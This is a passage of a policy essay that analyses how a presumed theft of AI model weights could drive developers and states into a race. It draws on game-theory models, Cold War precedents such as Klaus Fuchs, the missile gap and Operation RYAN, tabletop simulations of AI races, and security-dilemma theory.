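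Some evidence suggests that leading developers see themselves as playing an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These public statements are not binding, however, and a developer that secretly preferred to race alone would probably say the same.

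Beliefs about the rival don't always matter. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must each either pause work on superintelligence or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary how bad a catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. Depending on these, the states end up in one of four worlds:

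- In "safe harmony", a catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause, whatever the other does.
- In "preemption", both states race, because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind it races.
- In "trust", the states are in an assurance game, and each pauses if it expects the other to.

A false belief about the other state's plans can sustain itself only in the world of trust. Each of the other worlds has a single stable outcome, so a state that misjudges its rival there should discover its mistake.

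A theft might move the states from one world to another. Roussel and colleagues find that preemption is most common when the states are almost level, and a theft of the leader's model would bring them closer together. But they find that a stable pause becomes easier when winning brings less advantage, as it would if the loser could soon copy the winner's system. The small table of payoffs shows the same two opposing effects.

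### Trust between firms that can stop

The assurance game is played once, and neither side can see what the other does and respond. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can observe each other imperfectly. Both advance a technology at the same speed, and each can choose to stop but cannot restart. A disaster may permanently end both firms' profits while either continues, as in the economic model Clark describes. A firm that has stopped still earns from what it has built, but loses ground to a rival that continues. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and the race is more transparent when the average delay is shorter.

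Each firm also fears that its rival may be a "crazy" type that will never stop. Trust, in this model, is the belief that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh look at a stage when the technology is already so dangerous that a rational firm would stop immediately if it knew that its rival would too. They find three zones:

- **Low trust.** Neither firm ever stops, and the disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust.** Rational firms may both stop immediately, or both may race forever. Each outcome is stable if the firms expect it.
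- **High trust.** Two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes much less likely as trust rises. If the odds that the rival is rational are three times what this zone requires, the probability is at most one in nine.

The low-trust zone comes close to a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Two rational firms would both like to stop, but they continue until disaster because each thinks the other will probably never stop. Each correctly expects its rival to continue but is wrong about the reason, since the rival is acting on the same belief.

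The trust the firms need depends heavily on the circumstances. With the paper's example values and an average delay of two units of time, the low zone is below a 9% chance that the rival is rational, and the high zone is above 17%. A firm would have to be more than 90% sure that its rival was crazy before disaster became certain. But the example assumes patient firms and a very dangerous technology. If the disaster rate is 0.6 per unit of time instead of 1, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the boundaries rise to about 64% and 90%. In that case, if trust fell from 70% to 60%, neither firm would stop a race that both could have stopped before.

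A developer that presumes a theft may well lose trust in its rival. It might reason that a rival willing to break into its systems would never keep to a limit. That doesn't follow, because a rational rival might steal and still want to stop before a disaster. If no theft took place, the developer has lost trust for no reason.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms don't trust each other, more transparency can at first make matters worse, because the firms have two ways of stopping and faster news affects them differently. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, which faster news makes safer because a rational rival will notice sooner. Alternatively, both can stop at an agreed time. Each is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both do so, neither stops. Faster news strengthens this temptation by reducing what a firm loses while it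 waits for proof.

In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and time is measured in units of the average wait for a disaster if the race continues. If news about its rival takes more than about 2.3 units on average to reach each firm, the two can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, neither ever stops. Early stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay is below 0.56 units. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore end a fragile truce, while a large improvement would strengthen it. Even instant news cannot fully replace trust, because both firms in this example still race to disaster if each sees less than about a 5% chance that the other is rational.

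The analysis depends on the assumption that a firm that stops can't resume, which is unrealistic for AI because a company can restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, threatening to do so might prolong some races and support early stops in others.

### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

In a second model, firms can change speed whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than a firm can race. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but if it goes further, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The question is whether two firms that care only about profit would keep to the pace of safety research without a government to make them.

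When the risk of disaster is low, firms that start level at the safety limit will not pace themselves indefinitely. When the risk is high, pacing is stable, and a plan to race in all circumstances is not. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the speed of racing, and the middle range runs from a risk of 0.5 to 1.0 per unit of time. At a risk of 0.9, two firms that start level each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing together. But a firm with a small lead earns slightly less by slowing down for a rival that never slows than it would by racing. Both firms would therefore prefer to pace together, but each is right to race if it expects the other to race.

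Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their progress. Each firm develops models internally and releases them after a fixed delay, and only released models bring in profits or create risk. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can now build up a lead before its rival finds out, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Applying their formula to the example, with the risk held constant at 0.9 whenever the leader is beyond the safety limit, gives a maximum delay of about 0.6 units of time, roughly half the average time before a disaster in a race. At a risk of 0.7, the maximum delay is only 0.2. At high risk, pacing can survive any delay, but joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

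A presumed theft would probably make this problem worse. The firms in the model know each other's starting positions, but a developer that presumes a theft doesn't know its rival's. If the developer also becomes more secretive, an innocent rival has to wait longer to learn whether the developer is still pacing.

Spies inside a rival's laboratory could reveal a secret sprint sooner, but only to their own side. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators access to internal models, which could help both sides detect a sprint sooner.

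### When knowing more makes a race riskier

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to contradict the idea that openness helps. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed, randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

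Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, it considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021).

Armstrong and colleagues compare the risk in three cases, where teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or not even their own. The table applies their formulas to two races, each between two teams.

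| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous condition in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting safety would win it the race. In the first race, the more the teams know, the more likely a disaster is. The second race illustrates an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out. When teams mind losing less and differ little in capability, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.

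When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and a theft that cut its lead to 0.1 would raise the risk to 90%. A leader that merely believed its lead had shrunk this much might take the same risk unnecessarily. Suspicion could also increase the risk by increasing enmity. With a lead of 0.25, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if enmity rises from 0.5 to 1.

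In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, which exaggerates how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states by adding a measure of how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 98% chance when it is 20.

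They find that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Unless a small lead is almost certain to win the race, the first effect is stronger, and it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead is that decisive. People who expect AI to give the first developer lasting dominance often have such a race in mind.

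Emery-Xu and colleagues also recall that uncertainty about Germany's progress pushed the United States to build the atomic bomb quickly. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Germany never built a bomb, so the fear was not a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it still made the United States hurry.

A real theft and an imagined one would affect a trailing rival differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A successful theft could close the gap and lead it to take the risk. The leader's false belief in a theft would not directly change the trailing state's choice, because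 that state knows it has stolen nothing. Any effect would have to come through the leader, which might rush or cut safety in response to an advance that its rival hadn't made.

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. treat each side's capability as random and independent of its rival's. Theft would break that assumption, because the thief's capability would depend on what its victim had built. Their results are therefore a better guide to how developers might react to a smaller lead than to how theft would shrink it.

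The disagreement about openness is also smaller than it looks, because the two papers consider different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A developer may be alarmed to learn that a rival is close behind but reassured to learn that the rival has slowed down. A thief who copies a model learns a lot about the owner's capability at that moment but very little about whether the owner is about to slow down. That counts against habryka's suggestion that the great powers might be safer with access to each other's systems, unless the access also lets each side see whether the other is still training.

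## What Cold War cases and simulated AI races show

Formal models describe how frightened rivals would act if they followed certain rules, which real governments may not follow. Nobody has confirmed the theft of a leading AI model, so the nearest evidence comes from the Cold War. In 1950 the United States discovered that a spy had given away nuclear secrets, so we can examine whether a known theft led to faster development. Between 1957 and 1961 it believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, then learned that this was false. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union told its spies to look for signs of a surprise attack, and they reported some.

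### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1944 to 1946 as part of the British delegation. He had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1942. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the "Super".

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
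| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 30 October 1949 | The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommend against building the Super |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London |
| 31 January 1950 | President Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| 1 February 1950 | Truman learns about Fuchs |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman secretly approves preparations to produce the bomb |

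Fuchs confessed four days before Truman announced the development of the H-bomb, but the historians Galison and Bernstein found that Truman heard about Fuchs only the day after the announcement. Popular accounts such as *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) nevertheless connect the two events. The physicist Herbert York later claimed that the three officials who advised Truman on the decision already knew about Fuchs, but Galison and Bernstein found no evidence for this from the time, and a good deal against it.

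Pressure to build the hydrogen bomb had been growing since the Soviet atomic test. Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the weapon since the war, wrote in October 1949 that the American position would be "hopeless" if the Russians demonstrated one first. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, warned the same month that the Soviets might have given it top priority. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. None of them mentioned a theft in making these arguments. Truman's three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, and he approved it in a seven-minute meeting.

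Truman first approved a fairly modest step, though. In his letter (1950), in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and left the Commission and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work. The order of 10 March went much further, endorsing preparations for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. Galison and Bernstein conclude that fears about Fuchs helped push Truman into this, along with other pressures, including a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve in a war.

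The Soviet test probably led the United States to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and the discovery of Fuchs's theft affected how heavily it committed itself. It is hard to say how much that discovery contributed to the March order, because the military assessment arrived in the same few weeks and Truman had wanted the bomb anyway.

The theft mostly strengthened people who already wanted to hurry. Lewis Strauss, the bomb's leading supporter on the Atomic Energy Commission, told the director of the FBI that the case would "very much reinforce the hands of the President". Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory, and Hans Bethe, who had headed its theoretical division, still opposed the decision. Strauss planned to show Bethe parts of the confession to persuade him, but Bethe agreed to help only after the Korean War began in June. Discovering a theft may likewise give people at an AI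 developer who already favour speed a better argument without changing the minds of those who favour caution.

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report an estimate that the secrets Fuchs passed on brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by one or two years. If that is right, the theft alarmed the United States twice, first through the Soviet test, when most American officials still knew nothing of the theft, and again when Fuchs confessed. A real theft can therefore lead its victim to speed up even if the victim suspects nothing, because the victim reacts to the thief's progress.

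### What had Fuchs given away?

After officials learned of the theft, they still had to guess what the Soviets had gained from it. McMahon, Strauss and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, assumed the worst. Senator Millard Tydings said publicly that Fuchs would save the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme "perhaps a year or more". Oppenheimer, who knew what the 1946 conference had covered, disagreed. He told officials on 27 February that if the Soviets had made any advances from what Fuchs gave them, they were "marvelous indeed". Truman signed the March order less than two weeks later.

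Oppenheimer was closer to the truth about the American design. The Super was to be a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which an atomic bomb would ignite at one end. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations at Los Alamos showed that igniting it would take enormous quantities of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen. The reactor time needed to make a kilogram of tritium could instead produce enough plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it and go out. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still left open whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. The design that worked used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before igniting it. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam conceived it in early 1951, almost five years after Fuchs left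 Los Alamos.

Bethe concluded in a secret 1952 history, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained, that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. He thought Americans should be happy if the Soviets had followed it, because the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort.

Soviet records that became available after Hirsch and Mathews wrote suggest that this account is too simple. In March 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a fuller description of the Super, including an early scheme for using radiation to compress a small amount of fuel in the igniting stage. A few months later the Soviet government ordered its physicists to study whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. The stolen design was a poor guide to building one, but it seems to have convinced the Soviet leadership that the Americans were working on one. The theft may therefore have given the Soviets more urgency than technical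 help.

It also counts against Oppenheimer's claim, made over lunch during the advisers' meeting in October 1949, that the Soviets would build the bomb if and only if the United States did. The Soviets had already begun to look into it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was also unconvinced, and asked how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. American restraint might still have slowed the Soviets down. York thought it very probable that they would have had their bomb much later if the United States had not tested one.

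Part of his reason was that the American test may have given away the secret. The first full test, code-named Mike, scattered debris in November 1952 that anyone could collect from the air. Compression leaves unusual heavy isotopes behind, and Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent scientists could have inferred from them how the bomb worked. The British told him they had learned it this way, from the debris of a 1955 Soviet test. He could not prove that the Soviets had done the same with Mike, and Soviet weapons scientists later denied it. Still, Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, had asked for the test to be postponed partly for this reason. Teller had wanted it four to six months sooner. If Bush was right, rushing to get ahead of a presumed thief risked giving away something more valuable than anything Fuchs had taken.

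The comparison with AI is weakest on the value of what was stolen. Fuchs gave the Soviets a flawed plan for a hydrogen bomb that nobody had built. Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb, because the model's abilities are already known and the thief can run it. A thief who takes a laboratory's research plans is in the same position as the Soviets in 1948, and might spend a year on an idea that the laboratory is about to drop.

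### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the first satellite, Sputnik. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have a large force of ICBMs, which could reach the United States in about half an hour. A year after the test, they estimated that it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians compared such figures with the Pentagon's plans for its own missiles and spoke of a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy made a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

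The estimates for the middle of 1961 fell a long way as that date approached.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 |
| --- | --- |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | About 4 |

The three figures for 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles the United States built in response, gave the highest. The agencies had largely the same evidence, so much of the difference must have come from their different assumptions about Soviet intentions and factories.

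The evidence for the missile gap was thin. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) includes an admission from the period that the agency did not know exactly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and that the Soviets did everything they could to hide the number. They also encouraged the overestimate. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his rockets for years. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he later conceded that his first ICBM had been "only a symbolic counterthreat". It was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers, and his engineers were working on a better one. A rival that is behind may prefer to look dangerous, so it may not try to correct an exaggerated fear. An AI company that needs investors has a similar reason to let people think that its next model is better than it is.

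Satellites of the Corona programme began to return photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer they had covered more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. The new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. But the photographs also showed that some fears were justified, because they confirmed that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

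Despite good photographs, the head of Air Force intelligence dissented from the September estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, rising to 250 by mid-1963. He argued that the first Soviet ICBM had been available early and had performed well, so the Soviets must have deployed it in substantial numbers. He treated the lack of visible launchers as a gap in coverage, which had some basis, since the satellites had seen only a little over half of the likely areas. A developer that believes its model was stolen can explain a lack of evidence this way indefinitely, because it will never have searched every place where a rival might keep a copy.

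### Did the truth slow the build-up?

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, looked at satellite photographs in January 1961 and said in February that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, according to Military Wiki. In March, Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for money to build missile submarines sooner and to double production capacity for the Minuteman, a new American ICBM. The build-up continued after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titans and 41 submarines carrying a total of 656 missiles.

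Correcting the mistake seems to have limited the build-up, though it didn't reverse it. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, had pressed for about 10,000 Minutemen, according to Gresham on the Warfare History Network website. Without the photographs, McNamara would have found it harder to stop at a tenth of that number.

By 1961 the missile programme no longer depended on the belief in a missile gap that had helped to start it, because factories, contracts and military careers now relied on the programme, as did members of Congress who had campaigned against the gap. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that when Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minuteman missiles if half as many would be enough, McNamara answered that it was the smallest number they could take to Congress without getting murdered. There were also respectable military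 arguments for a large force, such as the need to have enough missiles left after an attack.

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy announced that the United States was well ahead, which showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. He sent missiles to Cuba the next year, partly to close the gap quickly. Under his successors the Soviet Union built ICBMs faster than the United States had, and it overtook the American number at the end of the decade, about ten years later than Americans had originally feared. We can't tell how much of this the American build-up caused because, in the view of American analysts, the Soviets had wanted a force of several hundred from the start.

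For AI developers, this suggests that proof that a rival has not stolen anything would be most useful before the response to the assumed theft has its own budget and supporters. If a developer has already bought the chips, hired the staff and promised investors a model by the spring, learning that its rival is further behind than it thought may only make it more confident of winning. Such proof would also be much harder to get than photographs of missile launchers.

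### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service (the KGB), told a closed meeting of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. He announced a worldwide effort to detect a surprise attack in advance. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Most of what we know about how RYAN worked abroad comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Moscow sent its officers lists of signs to watch for. They were told to count the lit windows and cars at government buildings at night, track the movements of important officials and watch for drives to collect more blood. They were also told to find out whether the price paid to blood donors had gone up, although blood donors in Britain are not paid.

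According to Gordievsky, he and his colleagues did not believe that an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for signs of one, and an officer who reported none would look lazy or disloyal, so they sent what they found. Headquarters received alarming reports from several capitals at once, took them as confirmation, and asked for more. Officers could send such reports without lying, because the signs also appeared for innocent reasons. If officers watch for 20 signs, and each has a 10% chance of appearing innocently in an ordinary month, they will see at least one in 88% of ordinary months.

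The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power, using tens of thousands of weighted items of information. Its designers thought 60% was enough to be safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45%. Because the score looked precise, people could easily overlook how much it depended on the weights somebody had chosen.

Tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union were high by late 1983. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence plan. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States was about to deploy its first missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO held such exercises every year, but this one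 used new message formats and included periods of radio silence. KGB headquarters sent its stations a telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases, and the Soviet military put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness.

People still disagree about how close this came to war. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and that much of their alarm was propaganda meant to stop the missile deployments. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence, including Gordievsky's, and judged that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who edited a collection of the declassified documents, also takes the danger seriously. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that there was no war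 scare. In his view, RYAN was still a half-built system in 1983, Soviet commanders understood that they were watching an exercise, and the top leadership showed little sign of noticing it.

Miles makes the stronger argument about the leadership, since there is very little evidence that the Politburo feared an attack that week. The aircraft alert is harder to explain as propaganda, because the public couldn't see it. But armies often raise their readiness as a precaution when an opponent exercises nearby, so the alert doesn't show that anybody expected to use the weapons.

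Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in reply. The advisory board praised the decision but thought it lucky, because he had made it without knowing how alarmed the Soviets might be. A spiral would have continued with just this kind of answering alert. Better intelligence did help on the Soviet side, if we believe Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who later said he had assured his controllers that NATO was not preparing to attack.

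RYAN, the KGB's search for signs of a planned Western nuclear attack, is good evidence that an organisation can produce its own grounds for suspicion. It is much weaker evidence that leaders act on them, since the reports continued for years and the Soviet Union did not attack in response. A developer that tells its security staff to find signs of a theft should expect them to find some, such as an odd login or a rival's model that phrases an answer in a familiar way. Each month without an attack gave Moscow some evidence that the KGB had been wrong, but a developer may get no similar evidence that its model has not been stolen.

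### Stolen models in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when people played Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race. The game has four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. The chart leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams may keep their choices secret. They all reveal or submit their moves at the same time, and a facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice.

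Teams also have scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power. A team with strong cyber power can break into another's systems to steal or sabotage research. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a final roll decides whether the AI is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players. The three people who ran the games each listed what they had learned, then together sorted the lists into themes.

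Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common actions the facilitators saw across the games. Both governments and companies did it, governments more often, and teams sometimes bribed a rival's employees instead of hacking. This is the facilitators' joint impression, not a count of attempts or successes. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and a dramatic theft is easier to remember than a dull one that failed.

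The consequences of a theft depended on its timing. Late in a game, one bloc often led in cyber power while the other led in research, so a single theft could erase the research lead. Thefts in the final turns often surprised victims who had neglected their security. Some thefts led to cyberattacks or military action, and some to hurried negotiations. In other games nobody reacted, and both blocs deployed their systems and rolled for safety separately. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, whether or not there had been a theft.

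Some teams playing companies and governments expected a theft and used one of their two actions to pool their cyber power in defence, which left them with one fewer action for anything else. The defence did not always work, since the thieves could still win the roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a general race between companies in almost every game where research was public, but they don't single out teams that sped up because they suspected a theft. The games therefore give more support to the idea that theft disrupts a race than to the idea that presuming theft starts one.

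In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice to delay deployment because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to. In the few games where the powers agreed to slow down, at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret.

Some of this follows from the game's rules. The designers gave teams cyber power and secret moves, and players given such tools will look for ways to use them. Everyone also knew that the game would end that afternoon, so a team could cheat on the last turn without facing retaliation, while a real government has to live with its neighbours the following year. The designers deliberately made progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, which left little time to build trust. They also ran the game, ruled on its outcomes and wrote the study, as they acknowledge.

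*AI 2027*, the 2025 forecast in which China steals the weights of Agent-2, also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its agreement with Intelligence Rising is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both come from a fairly small community of people who have thought about stolen weights for years and would expect a theft before the exercises began.

Games like these can show that a chain of events is possible and can reveal a move that planners had missed, but they can't show how likely a real company or government would be to make it. About half of the games took place in Britain. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. The China they played was often the more careful power on safety, but it also attacked when an American company was about to win. Those choices are evidence about what Western people who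 worry about AI expect China to do, and a real American developer would rely on much the same expectations when deciding whether its rival had stolen its models.

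## The case that the rival is hostile and suspicion is correct

The spiral model assumes that both rivals mainly want to be safe. If one of them steals AI models to dominate the other, the victim rewards the theft by slowing down. The thief keeps what it took, closes the remaining gap while the victim waits, and learns that stealing works. In that case, the deterrence model applies, and the victim should be firm.

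In the assurance game, it takes little doubt about a rival to rule out restraint. In the earlier example, each developer valued joint restraint at 3 and racing alone at 2. Suppose the rival actually values racing alone at 4. It will race whatever the developer does, so the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The developer should hold back only if the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, so a 51% chance that the rival is of this kind is enough to justify racing. If the developer presumes that the rival already has its current model, the required likelihood of restraint rises to two-thirds, and a 34% chance of such a rival is enough.

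A rival that wants only safety can make the same calculation about the developer. Two developers that both want only safety may race because each sees a one-in-three chance that the other wants more than that.

### Greedy states and frightened ones

The American political scientist Charles Glaser calls a state *greedy* if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own security, such as wealth, prestige or ideology. Glaser (1997) explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the more common words "aggressive" and "expansionist" blur the important difference between greedy states and frightened ones, which may also expand. A state can also be both greedy and frightened. Glaser (1992) classifies states by both traits in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, which gives four types.

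| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not greedy | Little reason to compete | The spiral model applies |
| Greedy | The deterrence model applies | Neither model fits |

Glaser argued in a 1997 article that one-sided concessions to a greedy state that feels secure are always a mistake. If the greedy state is also afraid, concessions might still help, because the benefit of calming it could outweigh the conceding side's loss of strength. A government that wanted to dominate through AI but also feared an American breakthrough might steal less urgently if it had less to fear, though it would probably not stop. In a 2024 article, Glaser suggests that the main rivals of the United States are probably both greedy and insecure, and therefore especially hard to manage.

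The political scientist Randall Schweller argued that there is no security dilemma when one state is greedy, since the others have good reason to arm. That seems too strong, because if the greedy state is also frightened, its victim's rush to arm can still make it more dangerous.

A belief in the rival's greed can also change what a developer wants. Glaser points out that a state that seeks only security may want to get ahead of a greedy opponent even if that opponent holds back, because a weaker opponent is less dangerous. The state then has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. Some game theorists objected that a player's preferences shouldn't depend on who the opponent is, and Glaser accepted that a better treatment would need a game with several periods. Similarly, a developer convinced that China is greedy might refuse a joint pause that it could fully verify, because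 China could resume later. If China was not greedy, it would then face a developer that preferred to race even if China paused.

### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

*Offensive realism* is the theory that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because no authority protects them and they can never be sure what other states intend. John Mearsheimer is its best-known advocate. On this view, it matters little whether a rival is greedy or frightened, because states can't tell which it is and should prepare for the worst.

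Sebastian Rosato defends the claim about intentions in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief. Only a few people know a state's plans to use force, and they want to keep them secret. The plans are hard to infer from the state's goals, since historians with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance. Even knowing the goals might not help, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Conduct is also a poor guide, since great powers rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, and most weapons can be used for attack or defense. Finally, a state that is peaceful today may have new leaders in ten years. Rosato concludes that the United States and China are bound for intense competition even if neither is greedy.

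Glaser's 1997 article has a good reply to part of this case. If a rival's conduct is ambiguous, it provides no information and shouldn't change an estimate of the rival's greed. A developer that put the chance of greed at 30% before the rival built an ambiguous data centre should still put it at 30% afterwards. Treating 30% as 100% is an error that leads to overly provocative policies and, for AI developers, a greater danger of accidents.

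Rosato also requires more certainty than a developer needs. He shows that states can't be confident of each other's intentions, but in the assurance game, a chance between one-half and two-thirds that the rival would show restraint was enough. His point about future intentions is harder to answer, because Glaser agrees that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a developer that gives up a lead in AI may never regain it.

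### What does China want from AI?

The two accounts lead to opposite readings of the same Chinese conduct. Mahmood (2026) takes the hostile reading, arguing that distillation, theft and possible sabotage form one campaign in which Chinese companies and the Communist Party's security services work together, and that the US government "must go on offense" to deter it. The brief, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

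Mahmood's evidence is strongest on ordinary industrial espionage. Between about 2013 and 2018, a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, recruited people inside American and French aviation companies to copy engine designs. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer indicted in 2024, of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets. The aviation case began long before talk of a race to superintelligence, so it can't have been a response to one. China would probably have spied on AI companies however calmly they behaved. But China may be spying only to catch up.

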